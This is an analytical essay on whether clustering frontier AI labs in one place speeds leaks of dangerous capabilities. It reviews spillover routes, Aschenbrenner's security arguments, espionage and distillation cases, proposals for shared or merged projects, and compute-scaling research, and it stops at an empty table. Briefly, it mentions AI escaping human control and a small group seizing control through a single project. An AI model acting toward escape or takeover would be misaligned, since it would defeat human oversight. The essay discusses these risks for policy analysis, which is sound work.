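# Would clustering frontier AI labs together speed the spread of dangerous capabilities?

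## What clustering means and how technical knowledge spreads

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the best current level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, with a few others in the United States and China. Clustering, or co-location, means locating the staff of several such labs in the same city, district or campus. The arguments for and against clustering both start from the fact that people who work near each other talk. Regular contact may build trust between rival labs, which may make it easier for them to share safety practices or slow down together. It may also spread one lab's methods to the others.

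In an essay for the British site ConservativeHome, Petropoulos (2023) argued that labs cut corners because each fears that a competitor will make the next breakthrough, and that everyday dealings in a shared place would ease that fear. Petropoulos proposed "AI Development Sanctuaries", with London as a prime location, where developers would live and work as neighbours while still competing. Petropoulos discussed risks, chiefly that governments might fight over the labs or commandeer their technology, but did not mention leaks between neighbouring developers.

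A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could help cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. Labs seldom have a separate secret method for producing one. A training method that makes a model better at programming will usually also make it better at finding security holes in other people's software, so dangerous capabilities spread largely as ordinary technical advances spread.

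### Written and tacit knowledge

Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one organisation gains from another's research without paying for it. How easily this happens depends a good deal on the form of the knowledge. People can copy written knowledge, such as papers, code or settings files, and send it anywhere. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing and pass on mostly by working or talking together.

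A large training run can last for months, and the measure of the model's error sometimes jumps without warning. A published paper can give the model's size, the mix of data and the settings that worked. An engineer who has worked on several runs also knows which jumps settle by themselves, which ones mean going back to an earlier saved copy, and which point to a faulty chip. The same engineer remembers ideas that looked excellent on a small model and then failed on a big one, and labs rarely publish those.

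Secret knowledge isn't always tacit, though. An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that gives better AI performance from the same computing power. Some algorithmic secrets take years of practice to apply, and that skill usually spreads only when the people who have it move. Others fit in a sentence, and people can share them in seconds over dinner or by phone. Hearing "we tried that and it stops working at scale" could save a rival an expensive experiment.

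Researchers measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A lab that learns a secret method twice as efficient as its own doubles its effective compute without buying a chip. Many algorithmic secrets are also legally trade secrets, which are valuable information that the law protects because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

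### What can leave a lab, and by which route

A lab's methods can spread as ideas that someone can state, or as know-how that people carry in their heads. Its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, can also leave the lab. Anyone who obtains stolen weights can run the model with enough hardware and very little understanding of how it was made, while someone who learns an idea still needs chips, data, staff and time to build a model.

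| Route | What it mainly carries | Does it depend on where staff live? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Ideas, some know-how | Yes, though calls and group chats weaken the link |
| Hiring | Know-how, and the ideas that come with it | Partly: changing employer is easier without moving house |
| Publication | Ideas; weights too, if the lab releases them | No |
| Study of released products | Ideas, by inference | No |
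| Distillation | A share of the model's abilities | No |
| Theft | Weights, code, documents | Mostly no for hacking; partly for insiders and intruders |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The copier needs access to the other model's product, but can get it from anywhere in the world. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so copying one doesn't require access to the product. The concern about clustering is therefore mainly about conversation and hiring, and to a lesser extent theft by insiders.

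Hiring is the better documented of the two. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) treats workers' moves between firms as the channel through which tacit knowledge and frontier practices spread. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a small, dense network of people whose moves between frontier labs have carried knowledge from one to another. Anthropic is the clearest example. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it, according to Fortune. California does not enforce non-competes, contract terms that could block such a move by barring a departing employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time.

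Researchers can track job moves much more easily than conversations because enough job histories are public. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), for instance, draws on some 460 million American job records and links two firms whenever one has hired an AI worker from the other within five years. Nobody has a comparable record of what people tell each other informally. The evidence on spillovers therefore covers hiring better than conversation, and a small measured effect of hiring would not show that conversation is harmless.

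The risk of theft also depends on where model weights are stored, which is not where the staff work. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, rebuilding.tech's proposal for faster data-centre building in the United States, starts from the point that developers can put training clusters wherever there is power. Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by its competitor xAI, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances by the investor site Augment. Moving every researcher in San Francisco to another city would leave the machines in Memphis where they are, but it would change who meets the people with access to them.

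### Where the labs work now

The San Francisco Bay Area is the main cluster by a wide margin. OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and xAI have major sites in the suburbs to the south. Kaufman (2026) reports in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* that Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and that its offices in the city's Financial District now total nearly a million square feet. At the start of 2026, more than 1,300 of its roughly 2,500 employees worked in the Bay Area, according to The Real Deal (2026), a property-trade publication. The company has since doubled in size, so the share of employees in the Bay Area may have changed.

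TrueUp, a site that tracks technology jobs, put OpenAI's staff at about 7,000 in mid-2026. Of the company's 728 openings, 524 (72%) were in the Bay Area, with New York and Seattle at 11% each. Openings are an imperfect guide to where existing staff work, but Kumar reports in *OpenAI hiring surge targets 8,000 employees by 2026* that OpenAI, too, has about a million square feet of offices in San Francisco.

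Broader measures suggest the same pattern but need more careful interpretation. Shreyan Jain, in Gil's *Unicorn Market Cap 2026*, calculates that at the end of 2025 the Bay Area held about 91% of the worldwide value of private generative-AI companies worth over a billion dollars, with no other city above 2%. The figure measures company value, most of it in OpenAI and Anthropic, and excludes Google, Meta and Alibaba because they are publicly traded. Office demand is less concentrated. Moreira's *AI Office Demand Report* finds AI companies seeking 5.0 million square feet in San Francisco, nearly a third of the total across 17 American markets. As Dina (2026) points out in *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*, the publisher, VTS, sells software to landlords and tracks leases that tenants are pursuing as well as those they have signed. VTS's totals for individual San Francisco districts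 also add up to more than its figure for the city, presumably because one tenant can search in several districts.

These numbers don't describe AI workers in general, who have long been more scattered than the frontier labs. *AI Hubs in the United States* (Olander and Flagg, 2020) found that 27% of Americans with AI skills were in the San Francisco area, 13% in New York and 9% in Seattle.

London is a second cluster, made up largely of the same companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the Knowledge Quarter around King's Cross. Anthropic had more than 200 London staff in April 2026 and was planning an office for up to 800 in the same district, according to CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026). OpenAI has taken space at King's Cross for more than 500 people, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is expanding its London office to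 158,000 square feet* (2026).

China's leading developers are spread across several cities. ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are in Beijing, Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, MiniMax in Shanghai and Tencent in Shenzhen. These companies publish little about where their research staff work, so a comparison with San Francisco can only be rough. Beijing and Hangzhou are also clusters, across the Pacific from the American one.

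The American labs are also spreading out. Anthropic has leased a 466,000-square-foot building in New York, where it previously had 15,000 square feet, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). It also has offices in Dublin, Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru, and one in Zurich that it calls "research-focused". This expansion does not separate the labs in a way that would limit leaks. When two labs each open a branch in London, their staff gain a second city to meet in, and anything they learn there can reach headquarters the same afternoon through the company's own channels.

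### Compared with what

The claim that clustering speeds leaks is incomplete without a stated alternative, and people who disagree about clustering often have different alternatives in mind.

One baseline for comparison is today's pattern, in which many of the relevant people already live in the same metropolitan area and can meet in the evenings. Against that baseline, a new shared campus would change less than it seems to. People who already share a city would also share a site, including places like a canteen. A study that compares firms in one city with firms in different cities does not measure the effect of that added closeness.

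Clustering can also be compared with wider dispersal, in which whole companies, including their research staff, are in separate regions. Existing proposals to spread out AI development have aims other than preventing leaks. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development*, for example, argues for it on grounds of productivity, a broader range of perspectives and opportunity for poorer regions. It also acknowledges the classic case for clusters, which goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall in the 1890s. On this view, industries may grow faster and more efficiently when their firms are close together. That benefit and the risk of leaks come largely from the same process, the spread of knowledge between nearby firms. Regional economists welcome it because the knowledge they have in mind is mostly harmless.

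The remaining comparison is a single guarded site where staff from several labs work, with controls on who and what goes in and out. The nearest well-known idea is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries share. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, likens present AI development to a world in which each building is made by one person, short of time and expertise, because builders cannot or will not team up. A joint project would bring the builders together, and it would only have to prevent leaks to outsiders, since the partners share methods on purpose. A site where rival companies keep their own secrets is harder to run, because it must also prevent leaks between them.

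### Reaching a neighbour and reaching an attacker

How fast knowledge reaches a neighbouring lab doesn't determine how fast it reaches someone who would do harm with it. If an algorithmic secret passes from one San Francisco lab to another in a month instead of a year, no criminal group can build a weapon with it that month. Somebody first has to train a model with the method, and the group then has to get access to that model through an open-weight release, weak safeguards or theft. Leaked weights skip most of those steps. This distinction nearly disappears when the recipient is itself the danger, such as a hostile state with its own chips and engineers. Faster spread among careful labs could still raise the risk indirectly, by increasing the number of places that hold a dangerous model or by leaving the leading lab less time for caution.

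There are four views on clustering frontier AI labs. The most pessimistic is that people who live, socialise and change jobs in one place will carry dangerous advances between labs sooner. Those who favour clustering reply that it builds trust, and that calmer competition and better safety practice are worth some loss of secrecy. A more sceptical view is that location matters little, because publications, products, remote contact and hacking already spread the knowledge that matters. The fourth view is that a guarded site would let labs work close together without leaks, provided that its controls work on insiders as well as outsiders.

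## The case that clustering would leak dangerous advances

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the pessimistic case most fully. He worked on a safety team at OpenAI until it dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual work. In one chapter he accuses the leading American labs of handing their methods to the Chinese state through carelessness.

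Aschenbrenner doesn't write about clustering as such. But combined with the fact that rival labs share a city, his claims make an argument against it:

1. An expert can pass on a key advance in a short conversation.
2. Staff of rival labs in one city go to the same parties and move between the same employers.
3. A leaked method is worth as much to whoever gets it as a large increase in computing power.
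4. Leaks shorten the leader's lead, and a developer with a short lead has less time for safety work.
5. So bringing labs closer together costs safety.

### How much fits into a conversation

Aschenbrenner argues partly by comparison with quantitative trading firms, which make their money from secret mathematical strategies. Several people had told him they could give a competitor enough information in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thought many key AI secrets could be passed on as easily. Harris and Harris (2025) came to a similar view in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report that drew on more than 100 interviews. Current and former lab researchers told them that some single insights could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

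Nearly all of this evidence is anonymous testimony, though it is easy to believe where ideas are concerned. Harris and Harris point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers combined three conceptually simple techniques and, by the report's estimate, gained more than tenfold in efficiency. One technique is to use only a small part of the model for each piece of text. An expert can grasp that in a minute, but making it work in a large training run takes much longer.

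Aschenbrenner himself separates ideas from implementation details when he argues that labs could protect their secrets if they tried. When he wrote, thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. But probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if more need the basic idea. He would restrict the details to those dozens and watch them closely. Most lab employees at a San Francisco party could then give away little more than the idea. This restriction would help less if much of a breakthrough's value is in the idea.

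The example of trading firms counts against the worry about location. Aschenbrenner also cites them because they keep their secrets, and the one he names, Jane Street, has its head office in Manhattan, close to many competitors. Evidently people can live among rivals and mostly keep quiet about secrets they could explain in an hour. However, trading firms commonly hold departing staff to non-competes, which California's labs cannot do.

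The best evidence on social mixing is first-hand. Aschenbrenner writes that people "gabber at parties in SF" and that a spy could look through office windows. Harris and Harris report that they were receiving updates on frontier labs' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with the right social connections. They add that researchers in this circle recommend and hire one another through social networks, with little thought for national security. These accounts are good evidence that news spreads, but hearing that a rival has a big training run under way is not the same as learning how to repeat it.

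### What a leaked method is worth

*Situational Awareness* estimates that the leading labs' secrets are worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. Aschenbrenner bases this range on his estimate that better algorithms raise training efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times, which compounds to 10 times in two years and 100 times in four. He also expects some further gains from making models more usable. By his estimate, American export controls on chips perhaps triple the cost of compute for Chinese labs, so a year's worth of leaked methods would roughly cancel their effect.

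The large multiple is therefore the value of several years of accumulated secrets. One overheard remark would rarely be worth that much, even if an occasional insight is worth a factor of ten. The estimate also assumes that outsiders would otherwise stay years behind. Aschenbrenner expected this because the leading labs had stopped publishing, and he predicted a widening gap between secret and open models. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, counts the prediction that open models would fade as the essay's clearest miss. The secrets may have got out, or other developers may have found equivalent methods themselves. In the second case, a leak saves the recipient some months of work rather than a hundredfold in computing power.

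Aschenbrenner wanted labs to secure methods before weights because stolen methods would stay useful for longer. A thief who took the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would soon have had an outdated model, but one who took a method invented the same year could use it in every later training run, including the one that produces AGI. Weights become more valuable to steal than methods once a model can do AI research itself, because a thief could set thousands of copies to work at once. Aschenbrenner still wanted work on protecting weights to begin immediately, since secure data centres take years to build.

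This ranking of methods above model weights matters for clustering, because if theft of weights were the main danger, it would make little difference where researchers socialized. The ranking dates from 2024, and the reason for it weakens as labs get closer to models that can do research by themselves.

### Whose lead gets shorter

Leaks are dangerous in this argument because they shorten the front-runner's lead, which leaves less time for safety work. Aschenbrenner argues that a front-runner with a lead of one to two years has a reasonable margin to get safety right. It could, for instance, spend an extra six months making sure that a very capable system does what its developers intend. If the lead is only one to two months, he argues, the front-runner has no such margin and both sides race.

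He means America's lead over China, which does not shrink when a method passes from one San Francisco lab to another. The argument works only if the method then reaches China from the second lab, or if leads among American labs also matter, which depends on how labs behave under competition.

If clustering spreads a method to more labs, outsiders have more chances to steal it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance each year of stealing the method from any given lab that holds it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 20% if one lab holds the method and about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) if four labs do.

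By the same arithmetic, the most alarming claims about espionage weaken the case against clustering. Harris and Harris write that all the American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party, and advise assuming that the Chinese government already knows every algorithmic secret the labs have. Their evidence includes the judgement of a former defence official with long counterintelligence experience and a former intelligence official's account of unpublished Google research reaching Chinese university students. Outsiders can't check either. But if they are right, the chance of theft is already close to 100% at each lab, and sharing a method with neighbouring labs gives China almost nothing more. Clustering does the most harm when spies succeed only sometimes and a careful lab can still keep a secret.

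### Why a lab would tolerate weak security

Aschenbrenner argues that labs fail to guard even very valuable secrets because security is a tragedy of the commons. If strict measures slowed research by 10%, a lab that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals. If every American lab adopted them, the country would move at 90% of the speed but keep its lead, which he considers far better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen.

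The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, made the same point in a submission to the US government and called it a market failure. American developers are racing each other, so any developer that pays for protection against China's best state-backed hackers risks falling behind. The resulting delay hurts only the lab, while much of the harm from a theft falls on the public. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that his guess was that lab leaders expect only a mild penalty for bad security, whereas falling behind would mean losing their power and their "chance at glory".

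The institute proposes to reward labs for good security. In what it calls Special Compute Zones, the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large data centres, and in return would require security good enough to resist a hostile state. The proposal concerns data centres, so it would not prevent leaks through conversations between researchers in San Francisco.

This explanation fits leaks to foreign spies much better than leaks to neighbouring labs. A lab loses its advantage when a method it invented reaches a competitor across town, so it has a commercial reason to prevent that. Its employees may have different incentives, since a researcher who drops a hint may get one back, or a job offer, while the employer bears the loss. Once a rival has the method, the secret is only as safe as the less careful of the two labs keeps it. If clustering does spread methods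 faster, it also reduces what a lab gains by spending more on security than its neighbours do.

Labs have taken steps to improve security since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to counter state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Competing labs can evidently still spend some money on security, at least once they have grown rich enough to afford it.

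### The forecast of a leak by June 2026

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That window closed in June 2026, and the public evidence does not show that such leaks occurred as he described.

The best-documented theft was serious, but the thief used a laptop and an internet connection, and having a rival lab nearby would have made no difference. Prosecutors said Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied thousands of confidential documents over 18 months ending in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. Ding pasted the material into a notes application on a work laptop, exported it as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI hardware and the software it uses to train large models.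 A jury convicted Ding of trade secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge threw out the seven espionage counts in August, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The US nonetheless imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the affair in October, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

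Distillation did happen on a large scale inside the window. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of systematically training on the outputs of American models since at least late 2024. The companies sent millions of requests through many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, and the agencies called the practice the core of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained this way. Distillation on this scale is a large leak, but it doesn't reveal how the developer trained the model, so it doesn't leak the algorithmic secrets that Aschenbrenner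 was worried about.

Other reports confirm the common view that spies are interested in the labs. Hackers aligned with China posed as an Anthropic employee to steal the logins of AI policy experts, according to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026). *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026), a post on a conservative commentary site, says OpenAI uncovered a spy at its own office. The OpenAI case is evidence that someone can infiltrate a lab, but it doesn't establish that a key breakthrough reached China.

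None of this refutes the forecast, because successful espionage rarely becomes public and hints dropped in casual conversation go unrecorded. The strength of Chinese models doesn't show whether the forecast is right either, since leaks, distillation, published papers and the developers' own research could each explain part of it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the essay's predictions, describes DeepSeek's R1 model as an example of methods spreading through papers and reverse engineering. The forecast remains unconfirmed, and most of the publicly known leaks happened remotely.

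### From lax security to location

Most of the problems Aschenbrenner complains about don't depend on a lab's location. Skipping background checks and keeping files on easily hacked online services would be as dangerous in Ohio as in San Francisco. Harris and Harris describe at length how Chinese security services pressure researchers through relatives in China, which also works wherever the researcher lives.

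Aschenbrenner wants vetting, internal barriers and eventually a government-backed project in which all research staff work inside secure facilities. He does not propose moving the labs apart, and his argument gives no particular support to doing so. Taken to its conclusion, it leads to guarded sites, possibly a single one.

Some reasons to worry about location hold up apart from the general complaint about security. One is that a cluster is convenient for human spies. US intelligence has warned that China uses honey traps as well as hacking to get at AI technology, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). An agent living in San Francisco can meet people from several frontier labs without leaving town, and would have a harder time if each lab were in a different state. This is a plausible inference about how spies work, but not a documented pattern.

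Harris and Harris make the only explicit argument about siting. Laser microphones and similar devices can pick up conversations inside an office, and in a dense city an adversary can hide such equipment among ordinary businesses. They therefore recommend building new research facilities on undeveloped land far from cities, though they admit that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco. This is an argument against downtown offices, whether or not other labs are nearby. Four labs could share a fenced campus in the desert and still follow the recommendation.

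The parties the pessimists complain about already happen, so their claims are less relevant to whether labs should share a new campus than to whether they should stay where they are or disperse widely. Moving the labs to separate regions would end most chance meetings but wouldn't affect hacking, distillation or recruitment by email. How much leakage would stop depends on how much of it comes from people living near each other, which neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris tried to measure.

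## The case for bringing labs together

People who want AI labs to be closer together make two different arguments. The first is that rival companies should stay separate but share a location, so that their staff get to know and trust each other. The second is that rivals should merge their work into one project, which would leave fewer competitors to race and fewer networks and buildings to defend. Only the first argument requires the labs to be near each other, because a merged project could have staff in ten countries.

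Both begin with a worry about racing. In an argument mostly about the United States and China, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a race encourages secrecy, makes it harder for racers to cooperate on safety research, and tempts programmers to loosen restraints.

### Trust between neighbours

Petropoulos proposed his "AI Development Sanctuaries" in May 2023, a month after Google merged its two AI divisions, DeepMind and Google Brain. He saw the merger as a sign of how hard it had become to keep up. He believed developers wanted to slow down, and he hoped that everyday contact would free them to do so.

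He claimed that even a marginal increase in trust could slow the pace somewhat, though he didn't expect it to end the race. He wanted the labs to keep competing because competition improves the chances of finding the best solutions. Since trust takes time to build, he wanted to start at once.

Petropoulos imagined the sanctuary as a large site with data centres, very large supercomputers, new power supplies and housing for researchers. The British government would override local planning objections. The labs' machines would be near their staff, which is not the case at most labs today.

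He also expected that having everyone in central locations would make monitoring easier, though he didn't say who would monitor the labs or what they would look at. An inspector can visit one district more easily than five cities, but most of what an inspector would want to see is on computers, and access to those depends much more on the company's consent than on its location.

The other benefit is that trailing labs could join the leader more smoothly. Petropoulos thought that as AI came close to being able to cause catastrophic damage, these labs would have to drop their own projects and help the leader, which would then have time for safety work. OpenAI's charter already had an "assist clause" to this effect. Researchers who had lived side by side for years could make the switch quickly. The sanctuary would then become something like a joint project, and labs would deliberately share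 the methods they had been trying to keep from each other.

The risks Petropoulos discusses are political, and he answers them with a guarantee of immunity from any single government, including the local one. He thinks this guarantee would also attract labs. He doesn't explain what would make a host country keep that promise once the technology became valuable enough. The guarantee is also hard to reconcile with the vetting and protection against foreign spies that Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris want, since these come largely from the governments that Petropoulos would keep at a distance.

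Petropoulos doesn't discuss leaks between the labs, which is a more serious gap. A sanctuary could be worth having despite the leaks if the benefits of trust were large enough, but he never compares the two.

His argument holds only if the people who run the labs want to slow down and distrust of their neighbours is a large part of what stops them. If the pressure comes mostly from investors, customers or developers in China, friendlier relations in London won't relieve it. Trust between researchers must also influence the executives who decide when to train and release models, and the companies must be free to act on it. Brundage, discussing his own plan for a joint project, suspects that some forms of cooperation would need special permission from governments, because competition law has no exception for safety.

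San Francisco is a difficult example for this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic are already neighbours there, but they have still raced each other and shared only limited safety work. An online commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* complained that most of the safety research labs published had no direct application, and that they shared little of the kind that matters for products because that would give valuable intellectual property to competitors.

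A defender of sanctuaries can reply that San Francisco isn't one, because nobody designed it for cooperation and it has no common monitoring. Nobody knows whether the same companies would have behaved worse in separate cities. That reply is fair, but it credits much of a sanctuary's benefit to monitoring and deliberate agreements, which labs could have without moving. It is also unclear whether neighboring labs would pick up each other's caution or haste.

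### A leader with no rival close behind

Brundage proposes a civilian project that pools the resources of many companies and countries and eventually becomes the clear leader in AI. He argues that several companies now have similar abilities and none has time to work out safety norms. They keep secrets to protect their competitive advantage, but staff constantly move between them, which makes secrecy difficult. A project far ahead of everyone else could take its time. Even a small rival that ignored safety altogether couldn't catch up, so the argument for consolidation doesn't depend on trust.

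Aschenbrenner would keep the leader ahead by keeping secrets from the runner-up, whereas Brundage would bring the runner-up into the project. Brundage adds that talent is scattered, so the best security engineer now helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most advanced model.

Brundage wants the partners to cooperate in stages, because thieves would probably steal the results if they pooled everything immediately. They would start with secure chips and data centres. They would then work together on safety, including by having each company's experts attack the others' models to find flaws. They would combine their methods to build more capable systems only after that.

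He expects that last step to speed up AI progress. Companies fairly often surprise each other when they announce new capabilities, which suggests to him that their secret methods only partly overlap. These surprises are also a small piece of evidence that labs can keep some secrets, at least for a while, even after years of sharing a city and swapping staff.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, accepts that merging all the Western projects, or closing all but the leading one, would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within a single project can race each other, and governments could instead restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that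 makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining American computing power could lengthen America's lead, giving it time to slow down later. But China might centralise in response, and a US government that had merged its labs to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Davidson and Hadshar can't tell which effect would be larger.

A global project that included China would remove the most important outside competitor. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), its members could then shift resources from development to safety research as they saw fit. Such a project would also take a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination between states. Members could still leak the shared project's insights to secret national ones, and another commenter under the Forethought note doubted that anyone could stop them.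 Consolidation would reduce racing only if the developers left outside were far behind and those inside really gave up their own programmes.

### Fewer places to defend

Merging labs also reduces the number of organisations that thieves can target. The critic who complained about unshared safety research in *Should there be just one western AGI project* illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the model weights of a single merged project. With three separate labs, they must divide their effort, so their chance at each falls to 33%, but their chance of succeeding at least once is about 70% (1 − 0.67³). The critic also expected some companies to care less about security than others, which would give attackers an easier target.

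The result depends on how much harder attackers would try against the merged project. With three labs, the chance of a successful attack on each would have to fall to about 21% before the three together were as safe as the merged project. Merging would also backfire if it attracted so much extra effort that the single project's risk rose from 50% to more than 70%. Davidson and Hadshar take this possibility seriously. China would see a merger directed by the US government as a sign that Washington considered AGI decisive, and could attack more heavily before the defences were ready.

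Size also affects security. In the same discussion, a defender of the note compared three labs of 100 people each with a centralised project of 1,000. The centralised project would have fewer security systems but more than three times as many people who could leak information, take bribes or turn out to be spies. It would probably get better protection from the government, but the same commenter thought the government could protect two to five projects very strongly, in which case merging would add less. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which sets out precautions for an American government project, warns that a careless or insecure one could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

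None of this helps the case for neighbouring labs very much. Three companies on one campus still have three networks and three sets of managers, and each company could still unknowingly hire a spy. They could share a fence and guards, but these would mainly help against intruders on foot. The benefit comes from having fewer organisations, and moving companies next door to each other doesn't reduce their number.

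### Where a joint project would put its people

Most proposals for joint projects don't call for everyone to work in one place. Brundage says his could be "physically decentralized". The part of his plan closest to clustering is that companies might build secure data centres as a joint venture, sharing a power supply and guards from the government while each keeps its own chips. He would also experiment with dividing the project's algorithmic secrets so that no single leaker could reveal them all, though he admits this would be hard on the project's culture and might make outsiders trust it less.

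Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a partnership of middle-sized powers with "a few core facilities", fewer than the number of member states, to gather a critical mass of talent. They point to Meta, which had plenty of data and computing power but seems to have struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Their aim in bringing researchers together is better research. The partnership is meant to free its members from dependence on American and Chinese AI, and it would add another frontier developer. By the racing argument, that is a step in the wrong direction, although Abecassis, Barry and colleagues hope that having to compete with a responsible developer for researchers would push others to behave better.

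*Building CERN for AI*, a European plan from CFG, the Brussels think tank where Petropoulos now works, makes the most explicit use of location as a security measure. It proposes putting sensitive research in a central facility with dedicated in-house teams and very little outside collaboration. Less sensitive programmes could run at partner institutions across Europe. Outsiders' access would depend on how much the members trusted them. People inside the facility would work closely together, as in the sanctuaries, but the plan deliberately limits whom they work with.

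A project could also put its data centres and researchers in different places. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes putting half the data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, with each founding member holding only part of the encrypted model weights. The project would hire one or more companies to do the development, so the researchers could presumably stay in San Francisco. The author hoped that even a temporary monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at a critical time, but has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI do what its developers intend.

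### The danger of a single project

Davidson and Hadshar conclude, very tentatively, that centralising Western AI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because a single project would hold enormous power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the project's misconduct. The rest of the world would have less access to the best AI, and the project would be closely tied to one government. Davidson and Hadshar worry that a small group could use the project to seize permanent control.

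Brundage replies that people can concentrate the technology in one project and still spread control over it widely. Governments and the public could help write the rules for how the AI behaves, the most important decisions could require approval from more parties, and randomly chosen citizens could make some of those decisions. He compares this with electricity, where governments accept monopolies but impose duties on them. Davidson and Hadshar answer that such checks are easier to remove than competitors, and ask what would stop a project from ignoring the checks once it was powerful enough.

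Their conclusion depends partly on two judgments, that the risk of disaster from AI escaping human control is below 10% and that the government could secure several projects at once. They accept that they could be wrong about either. Someone who thinks that loss of control is much more likely, or that only one project can be made secure, has a stronger reason to favor merging the labs and accept the concentration of power.

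## The case that location matters little

Sceptics doubt that relocating researchers would change much. They argue that computing power, more than any method, decides which lab leads, so a leaked method helps a rival less than people fear. They add that methods spread anyway through papers, products and distillation, regardless of distance. The evidence for both claims comes from research on why models improve and how quickly followers catch up. Most of that research was not about where labs are located, so applying it to clustering takes some care.

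### How much of the lead is computing power

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), three MIT researchers, asked in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* whether leading developers owe their position to scale, to methods that everyone shares, or to methods of their own. They recorded how 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated each model's training compute with a standard formula, multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text.

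They then converted each score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. A score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 90% becomes about 2.2. On this scale each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount, so they could fit one equation to all the models:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

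The period effect is what developers in general gained over time, and stands for shared progress. The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call a company's "secret sauce", is its consistent advantage over small developers with the same compute. It includes better data and engineering as well as unpublished methods. The remainder is specific to each model.

These effects can be expressed as amounts of compute. The period effect for the last months of the data is 0.69, and dividing by 0.79 gives 0.88. Shared progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.88, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get a score typical of late 2024. That is roughly three and a half times a year, which is close to the rate behind Aschenbrenner's estimate of what the labs' secrets are worth, but this part of the gain had already reached developers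 generally.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times the compute. They also compared the first model that passed a modest score of 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer that did so. The table gives each factor's contribution to the change in log-odds.

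| Factor | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
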